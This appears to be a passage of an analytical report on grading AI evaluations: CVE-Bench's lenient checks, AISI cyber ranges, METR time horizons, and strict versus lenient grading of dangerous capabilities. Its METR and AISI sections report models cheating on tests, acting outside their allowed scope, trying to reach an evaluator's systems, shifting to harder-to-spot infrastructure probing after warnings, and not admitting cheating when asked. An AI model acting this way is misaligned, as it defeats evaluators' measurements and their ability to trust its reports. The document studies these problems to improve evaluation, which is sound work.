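Because expert reviews are slow, Patwardhan and colleagues also built a grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The scale makes this five-point gap look smaller than it is. A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and agreement is 1 minus the distance between two verdicts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above that floor, about three-quarters of the experts' 20.8.

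Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. It was lower for OpenAI's own strong models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favour their own output. A grader with this bias is least dependable when its developer compares a new model with its predecessor, which is the comparison the developer cares about most. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend expert grading and did not publish automated scores for the full set of 220 tasks.

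GDPval scores are weak evidence of AI research ability. The tasks come with precise instructions, whereas research involves working out what to do. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length. The 220 tasks include five from each occupation, and the automated grader can't handle three of the five for software developers, the occupation closest to AI research, because it can run only Python.

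## CVE-Bench and the UK cyber ranges: grading simulated attacks

A script can grade a simulated cyberattack by checking how the target changed, without a panel of experts or a rubric with hundreds of criteria. In CVE-Bench, however, the script sometimes failed to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. On the cyber ranges run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the harder problem is deciding how much credit to give an attack that completes only some of its steps.

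### CVE-Bench: any one of eight goals

In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) collected 40 critical security flaws in real web applications, all published in the US National Vulnerability Database in May and June 2024. They set up a working copy of each application and reproduced a known attack on it. This took 5 to 24 hours per flaw and proved that the task was solvable. Depending on the version of the test, the agent either receives the public description of the flaw or has to find the flaw itself.

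The agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals, such as making the site unresponsive, reading a protected table in the database or logging in as the administrator. Accepting all eight is fair to an agent that finds a different attack from the one the designers reproduced, but it also lets a single lenient check pass a failed run. If each check wrongly reported success in 5% of failed runs, independently of the others, the grader would pass 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of failed runs.

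### A trace in a log and a shortcut in the network

Two of CVE-Bench's checks were lenient. The first was for attacks that make a database pause and extract information from the length of the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, but the command can appear there without the database ever running it, so an agent could pass just by including the command somewhere in its request. Zhu and colleagues, who used CVE-Bench as the test case for their benchmark checklist, found that this raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points, equivalent to 13 of the 40 tasks.

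The second check was for attacks that make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had received a request, not who had sent it. The agent was on the same internal network, so it could pass by contacting the server directly, without attacking the application. The team became suspicious because agents kept passing this check in trial runs. When they made the server refuse outside requests, success rates fell by 10 points.

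They also redesigned the check for database delays. A sound check needs evidence that the database paused, because the text of a command shows only what the agent tried to do. According to Zhu and colleagues, cybersecurity experts confirmed that the repairs removed 33 points of overestimation. This total is smaller than 32.5 plus 10, perhaps because some runs benefited from both faults. The outside confirmation is useful because several people, including Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, worked on both the benchmark and the audit.

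Readers can't subtract these figures from CVE-Bench's published scores. The best agent in the original paper solved 13% of the tasks with five attempts at each, so its score can't include 32.5 points of false passes. The 32.5-point figure must come from other agents or another version of the grader.

*CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of self-improving security agents, reports that version 2.0 of the benchmark included the repairs. It also lists a February 2026 score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on a 34-task subset of the unrepaired version 1.0, which has 40 tasks. Some of those passes may be false, but even if false passes made up 32.5 percentage points of the score, the remaining 57.5% would be more than four times the best result of a year earlier.

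### Counting the steps of an attack

CVE-Bench tests one break-in at a time, but real attacks usually combine many actions. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to do them in sequence. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from beginning to end. The Last Ones simulates a company's network, and the full attack has 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and its attack has seven.

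An agent's score is the number of steps it completes, so it gets partial credit with every step weighted equally. The steps largely depend on one another.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

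Scores also depended heavily on the token budget. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. An attacker needs more money, but not more skill, to use a larger budget.

| Model and token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million | 9.8 | None |
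| Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million | 16 | None of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

If AISI had recorded only whether each run completed the range, all seven models in the 18-month comparison would have scored zero on both ranges. The first score above zero would have come in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Today reported two completions in ten attempts, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave the figure as three in ten. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the 95% interval is 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so the apparent doubling between the two versions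 of Mythos Preview could be partly luck.

### Whether the step counts gave warning

The step counts showed that models were getting further into the attack. By February 2026, the average number of steps completed had risen almost sixfold, and one run had completed more than two-thirds of them. Grading only on full completion would have hidden this progress, because every run would have scored zero.

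The step counts were much less useful for predicting when a model would complete the attack. At 10 million tokens, the average rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months, or 0.45 steps a month. At that rate, it would reach 32 steps in early 2030, but the first complete attack came two months after Opus 4.6. The comparison is a little unfair, since Mythos Preview had ten times as many tokens and a model can occasionally complete the attack long before its average reaches 32 steps. Even so, the trend in the average gave little reason to expect a complete attack in April. AISI's forecast from shorter hacking tasks was also too slow. In February it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend.

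Early results on Cooling Tower gave almost no sign that a model would soon finish it. The best run in the original comparison completed three of the seven steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish. AISI pointed out that this version got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range soon afterwards. When steps come in a fixed order, a low count may reflect one early obstacle, and the count can jump once a model gets past it.

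Steps also differ in difficulty. The best run in the original comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. An expert would therefore need an average of about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. Weighting steps by expert time would make the score more informative, but the weights would be uncertain because AISI later estimated that the whole range would take 20 hours.

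The completion rates also suggest that the later steps are harder. If an agent had the same chance of completing every step it reached, an average of 16 steps would imply that it finished about a fifth of its runs, and an average of 22 would imply nearly half. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, finished none of its ten runs, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished three of its ten. Both rates are lower than these predictions, though the samples are small.

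Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total. Its seven other runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of the improvement in the average came from the complete runs. The more important change was that Mythos Preview sometimes took over the whole network. A reader who saw only the averages, 22 steps and 16, might think it reliably got a little further.

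### What the ranges left out

The Last Ones is a small network of about 20 machines, according to The Decoder, and agents start with access to it. It has no security staff, little defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent that triggered an alert at every step would receive the same 32 points as one that nobody could detect. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

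RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing agents against active defenders. A range could also record how many alerts each run triggered and which step triggered the first one. Evaluators could then report how far an agent got before a security team would have had reason to respond.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route to the goal. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the agent must gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

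| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so excluding that run is reasonable. The times and costs come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

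This result shows the weakness of a score based only on the final goal, since a zero doesn't show how close the model came. The success rate went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, to 100% with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to remain difficult for some time. AISI also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

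However, a step count is harder to design for this kind of test, because AISI planted no attack route and so had no fixed list of steps to count. It could instead count gains that most successful attacks would need, such as control of a first machine or of one of the network's three parts. An agent that found an unexpected route might skip some of these gains, so the count would work better alongside the final result than in place of it.

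A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Zorz explains that they should have had to break into other machines first. The shortcut in CVE-Bench let an agent pass without attacking anything, but here the models still had no login details and had to take over the research systems, so their runs were real successes at a somewhat easier task. AISI plans to test agents separately from outside the network and from an existing foothold, which would show how much the error helped.

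Other conditions also made the attack easier. Zero Energy had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to alerts, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. But the attack was harder in that the small network left fewer ways in and the models had no human help or internet access. (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier cyber test in which agents with internet access acted against real people.) AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

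### Average runs, best runs and repeated attempts

The average number of steps describes a typical attempt, and the best run shows the furthest an agent has got. The best run can matter more for a dangerous capability, because one successful attack does the damage even if many failed before it. But a model with more runs has more chances at an unusually good result, and AISI's comparison at 10 million tokens used 15 runs for some models and 10 for others. Evaluators should therefore compare best runs only between models that had the same number of attempts.

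The chance of at least one success in k attempts is easy to calculate if each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, if p = 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt therefore has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It will still fail all ten 35% of the time, so a few failures prove little. After ten failures in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true chance of success per attempt is below about 26%.

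This calculation fits an attacker who can make many attempts, can recognise a success and loses nothing by failing. An attacker probing a server that nobody monitors may be in roughly that position. Irregular has also proposed measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt at a shorter hacking task cost about $10. At that price, an agent with a 10% success rate would cost about $100 per success, which would deter very few attackers.

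The formula overstates the danger when an early failure makes later attempts less likely to succeed. A company that notices the first attack may repair the flaw, block the attacker or disconnect the machine. An attacker in an undefended range can fail nine times and still succeed on the tenth attempt, but on a real network those failures could end the attack.

It also overstates the danger when attempts fail for the same reason. For example, *CyberEvolver* lists success rates of 7.0% and 12.5% on the original CVE-Bench when agents received a description of the flaw, apparently for one attempt and for five. If every attempt at every task had an independent 7% chance, five attempts would solve about 30% of the tasks, more than twice the 12.5% listed.

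The reason is probably that 7% is an average over very different tasks. A rate of 12.5% means the agent solved five of the 40 tasks at least once. If both figures come from the same five attempts per task, the agent succeeded in 14 of 200 attempts, all on those five tasks. Its success rate was then 56% on those five and zero on the other 35. An attacker set on one of the 35 would have gained little from trying again, but one willing to attack any of the 40 could have moved on to another target. Evaluators should therefore report success rates for each task before using them to estimate the effect of retries.

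An attacker can also spend the money on one longer attempt instead of several short ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that splitting a fixed budget across parallel attempts helped least on coding and mathematics tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment. Cyber ranges also have persistent environments, but that part of the study didn't include them. A long run in such an environment can build on what the agent has already learned and changed, while a new attempt starts from nothing.

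Some evaluators require more than one success, to rule out luck. McFadyen and colleagues made five runs under each set of conditions and count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it at least twice. This rule is sensible for comparing generations of models but strict for a dangerous capability. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 41% of the time, but at least twice only 8% of the time. One complete takeover of a network is already strong evidence that the model can do it, provided the grader is reliable. Repeated success is much weaker evidence when the grader is as lenient as CVE-Bench's original log check, because the same fault can pass every attempt.

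## METR's time horizon: whether rule-breaking runs count as successes

METR's time horizon reduces about a thousand runs on software tasks to one figure. Whether METR counts a few rule-breaking runs as successes can change that figure by a large factor.

### From task lengths to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR also used in its SWE-bench study. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

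METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The fit finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that closely resembles many others in the set.

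When a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, its chance on each individual task is usually higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

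The curve requires each run to be marked as a success or a failure, but some tasks produce a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs. Kwa and colleagues therefore set a success threshold for each of these tasks. In HCAST, a varied set of software tasks, the threshold is the human testers' target score. In RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If the threshold is a 30-fold speedup, a 29-fold speedup counts as a failure. A run that reaches the threshold by cheating counts as a success unless someone notices the cheating.

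METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows. In some runs, the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

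| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method is to count rule-breaking runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, or about a day and a half of work. Counting them as successes gives 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks. On the enlarged task set, the horizons of leading models released since 2023 had doubled about every 131 days. At that pace, the gap between the two figures is equivalent to about 20 months of progress.

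METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The largest is far beyond the range the tasks can measure. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research abilities and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

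### Why a few long runs matter so much

Suppose an agent makes 20 runs at each of four task lengths. It succeeds on 18 of the 15-minute runs, 15 of the one-hour runs, 10 of the four-hour runs and 5 of the 16-hour runs. The curve fits these rates exactly and gives a horizon of four hours.

Now suppose that in 10 of the 15 failures at 16 hours, the agent reached the target score by cheating. The table shows what happens as the evaluator counts more of these runs as successes.

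| Cheating runs counted as successes | Successes at 16 hours | Slope β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 20 | 0.79 | 4 hours |
| 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.51 | 9 hours |
| 8 | 13 of 20 | 0.36 | 25 hours |
| 10 | 15 of 20 | 0.26 | 96 hours |

Relabelling ten of the 80 runs as successes multiplies the horizon by 24. The last two relabelled runs add 71 hours, far more than the first eight together. As the success rate on long tasks rises, the curve flattens, so it falls to 50% only at a much greater task length. In the last row, the curve still predicts 61% success at 16 hours, and there are no tasks above that length to show whether it should then fall faster.

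The relabelling also shortens the 80% horizon (the task length at which the agent should succeed four times in five) from 42 minutes to 28, although the agent now has more successes and no new failures. The horizon falls because the flatter curve predicts lower success on short tasks, even though the results on those tasks haven't changed.

The same thing happens in METR's real data. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Using only the tasks METR had kept private lowered the horizon to about 7 hours. METR attributes that drop almost entirely to strong results on RE-Bench, which has only five tasks. Those results appear legitimate, so a few tasks can change a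 horizon this much without any cheating.

Failures on long tasks can lower a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the original task set, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI models than two-minute tasks. Their curve bends to allow for this, and it predicted held-out results better than a standard logistic curve. But a better curve doesn't settle whether a cheating run counts as a success, because researchers have to decide that before they fit the curve.

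More long tasks would help to estimate the far end of the curve more precisely. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

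### How often models cheat in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI published an analysis of cheating by five models in its cybersecurity tests. In each test, the agent must find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system. The agent may hack only within a defined scope, and AISI counts leaving that scope to reach the goal as cheating. The label doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

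All five models attempted to cheat. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the rates.

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate is 67 of 475 runs, and the counts for the other two OpenAI models imply that each also had 475 runs. With samples of this size, the differences among the three models could easily be due to chance.

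An AI monitor produced these rates by reading the record of each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already found. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. The rates also include failed attempts to cheat, so readers can't subtract the rates from the models' scores.

AISI also has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught, though reviewers could have missed some cases. AISI says it can "often" detect cheating by combining manual review with tools such as the monitor, but warns that these methods may become less effective as models improve.

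When asked, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. In some runs, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

Cheating can be much more common on other tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In terms of the error formula, the grader passed about 21% of the runs without an honest solution.

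### What a cheating run is evidence of

A run that reaches the answer through a shortcut is not evidence of the skill the task was meant to test. For example, an agent that finds a published solution online has not shown that it can break into the target. On this view, METR's standard method is right to give such runs no credit.

Yet the same run may be evidence of a different and more worrying ability. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and it set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Scoring that run as zero would be correct for the task but would leave out the attempt to reach those systems, which was the run's most important result.

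How much a shortcut shows about an agent's ability depends on how difficult the shortcut was. Reading an answer file that the designers left accessible takes almost no skill, while getting past a working security barrier may take more skill than the task itself. Evaluators therefore need to describe what the agent did, not just count the cheating runs.

A cheating run also doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. It may have cheated because it was stuck, or because the shortcut was quicker. On the impossible task, the model had no honest way to succeed. But if models cheated only when they were stuck, more capable models should cheat less on the same tests. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, though five models are too few to settle this. AISI thinks how developers train each model has a large influence on cheating.

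### Failure, exclusion or a new run

Each method of scoring cheating runs assumes something different about what the model would have done without the shortcut. The table shows each method applied to the invented data, with ten cheating runs at 16 hours.

| Treatment | Assumption about honest attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | All ten would have failed | 4 hours |
| Leave out | They would have succeeded as often as the other ten | 7 hours |
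| Count as successes | All ten would have succeeded | 96 hours |
| Rerun without the shortcut | None, because the evaluator observes the result | 6 hours, if three succeed |

Counting the runs as failures suits a user who needs the work done within the rules. It gives a cautious estimate of the model's ability, which is appropriate for advertising but can be a problem in a safety test. It also makes horizons harder to compare, because if two models are equally capable, the one that cheats more will have the shorter horizon. Cheating rates can differ widely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on a test by the safety company Gray Swan.

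Counting cheating runs as failures also requires a definition of a cheating run. *FrogNano* (2026), a study of a small coding agent, separates cheating that was present from cheating that could have changed the grade. For example, an agent may try to cheat by weakening a test, but this has no effect if the grader restores the original test before running it. If the agent also repaired the program properly, marking the run as a failure would be wrong. *Incident-Arena* (2026) similarly reports attempts, exploits and successful exploits separately. When calculating a time horizon, a passing run should be counted as a failure only if cheating could have produced the pass.

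*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) notes that an unearned pass isn't always cheating. A run that passes only because of a faulty check should lose its pass but not count towards the model's cheating rate.

Leaving out cheating runs can bias the result in the model's favour. In the invented data, it leaves five successes and five failures at 16 hours, a success rate of 50%. If the agent cheated only when it was stuck, its honest success rate was 25%. The more often a model cheats when it would otherwise fail, the more exclusion raises its measured success rate. Exclusion also removes the most data where cheating is most common, which for GPT-5.6 Sol included some of the long tasks that mattered most.

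Counting cheating runs as successes is hard to defend as a best estimate, but it gives a useful upper limit, which is the time horizon if the model could have done all of those tasks honestly. Counting them as failures gives the lower limit, and the honest result lies between the two if reviewers found all the cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that range is 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, which is too wide to be of much use.

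A rerun can narrow it, but only if the evaluator closes the shortcut first. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends paired comparisons of this kind, which measure how much of a score came from the shortcut. Repeating the task with the shortcut still open and keeping only the runs where the agent happens not to cheat provides more data but has the same bias as exclusion.

Telling the agent not to cheat doesn't fully prevent cheating. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, which could be harder for a reviewer to recognise.

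METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including the review of suspicious runs. Closing a shortcut adds time because it changes the task, so older models need new runs too, or their horizons will come from a slightly different test. An evaluator with limited time should start with the longest tasks, where a few changed results can move the estimate most.

A run with no detected cheating may still contain cheating that went unnoticed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that more dangerous tendencies would also have been visible. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. In that case, the lower rate of detected cheating would make the horizon look more trustworthy while hidden cheating continued to inflate it.

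## Whether tests for dangerous capabilities should grade strictly

A wrong score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can lead a developer to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability when it has one (a miss), or that it has one when it doesn't (a false alarm).

If a test misses a dangerous capability, the resulting harm can be severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. False alarms can also do harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that safeguards can restrict useful applications and slow development. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, add that unnecessary restrictions can make people lose trust in an evaluation and ignore it when a real risk appears.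 They call such an evaluation "too strict", meaning strict with the developer. A grader that is strict with the agent instead makes false alarms rarer, because it passes only complete and correct work.

### What developers and evaluators do

Evaluators who grade strictly want to be sure that a reported danger is real. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it removes a real obstacle to causing harm. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. A test that graded written protocols would therefore suggest a much larger danger than one that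 graded laboratory work. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and its result doesn't prove that AI had no effect.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports a similarly strict judgement by outside experts. They rated the model's direct answers to biology questions 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. They concluded that the model had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats.

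Strict grading can also suit a developer's interests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't implement adequate protections before its models reached the next capability level. A false alarm is very expensive under such a commitment, but the commitment also gives the developer a financial reason to prefer a test that rarely raises any alarm.

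OpenAI took the generous approach in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests on an upcoming model called Astra, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the level above "High" in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had confirmed the suspicion. Among other things, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. Waiting for that confirmation would have left the model under weaker controls, but this single case doesn't show how often such early warnings are correct.

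In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) defend the generous approach on statistical grounds. They want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also oppose harsh corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, because such corrections can hide real risks.

A developer can be cautious without passing bad work. Google DeepMind's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets "alert thresholds" below the level it considers dangerous, so that a warning comes before a model could reach that level between assessments. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin.

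Other evaluators report both a strict and a generous measure. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for both corrected and uncorrected results. Gekker and colleagues recommend matching the score to the threat. They would score a model acting alone on full completion, and a model helping a human attacker on sub-tasks, because the human could supply the missing steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 10-point rubric for laboratory protocols, on which a score below five means an essential component is missing. AISI then had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory.

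Publishing both measures also lets readers apply their own priorities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, in discussing the thresholds that trigger audits, that some people tolerate false alarms more readily than others.

### How likely a capability must be before a developer acts

Let P be the probability that the model has the capability. Acting means adding safeguards or delaying release, and has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_alarm from false alarms. Not acting has an expected cost of P × C_miss from misses. Acting is therefore better when

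P > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

Suppose an unnecessary delay costs $1 billion, and a missed capability has a one-in-ten chance of causing a net loss of $200 billion. A missed capability then costs $20 billion on average, 20 times as much as an unnecessary delay. The developer should act whenever the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. Nobody knows these costs precisely, but the example shows why a developer may need to act on a capability that the model probably doesn't have.

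*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) also applies the principle that the expected damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delays to beneficial uses.

### A lenient and a strict grader compared

Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test then gives one verdict on the whole model rather than on each run. A lenient grader passes 40% of models without the capability and fails 2% of models with it. A strict grader passes 2% of models without the capability and fails 30% of models with it.

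Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability.

| Result | Models with this result | Of these, have the capability | Probability of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, lenient grader | 574 | 294 | 51% |
| Fail, lenient grader | 426 | 6 | 1.4% |
| Pass, strict grader | 224 | 210 | 94% |
| Fail, strict grader | 776 | 90 | 11.6% |

Failing the lenient test is better evidence that the capability is absent, and passing the strict test is better evidence that it is present.

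If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the strict test can't change the decision. The experts' estimate of 30% is already above the 4.8% threshold for extra safeguards, and if the model fails the strict test, the estimate falls only to 11.6%. If the model fails the lenient test, the estimate falls to 1.4%, which is low enough to justify a release without extra safeguards.

A developer who treated every strict fail as permission to release would do worse than one who ran no test and always acted. If each false alarm counts as 1 point of harm and each miss as 20, always acting leads to 700 points per 1,000 models. Following the lenient test leads to 400 points, 280 from false alarms and 120 from misses. Following the strict test leads to 1,814 points, 14 from false alarms and 1,800 from misses. The lenient test leads to less harm than the strict one as long as a miss is more than about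 3.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) expresses the cost rule as a required strength of evidence. In this example, a fail would have to be at least 8.6 times as likely for a model without the capability as for one with it. The lenient test meets this requirement because a fail is 30 times as likely, but the strict test does not because a fail is only 3.3 times as likely.

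Using both graders gives more information than using one. If their errors are independent, a model that passes both has a 97% chance of having the capability, and one that passes only the lenient test has a 24% chance. The developer should take precautions in either case, but can make a much stronger argument to a government or a competitor with the 97% result.

A test for dangerous capabilities can be lenient by accurately grading an easier task that any dangerous model should be able to do. Karnofsky recommends easy-to-run tests of this kind, alongside "limit evals", the hardest practical tests of the dangerous capability itself. A model that fails the easier task would probably fail the hard test too. Developers who want to miss few dangerous models should make the task easier rather than use a faulty check, like the one in CVE-Bench that accepted a database command without evidence that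 it had run. A pass on the easier task still shows that the model can do something specific.

### When generous grading stops working

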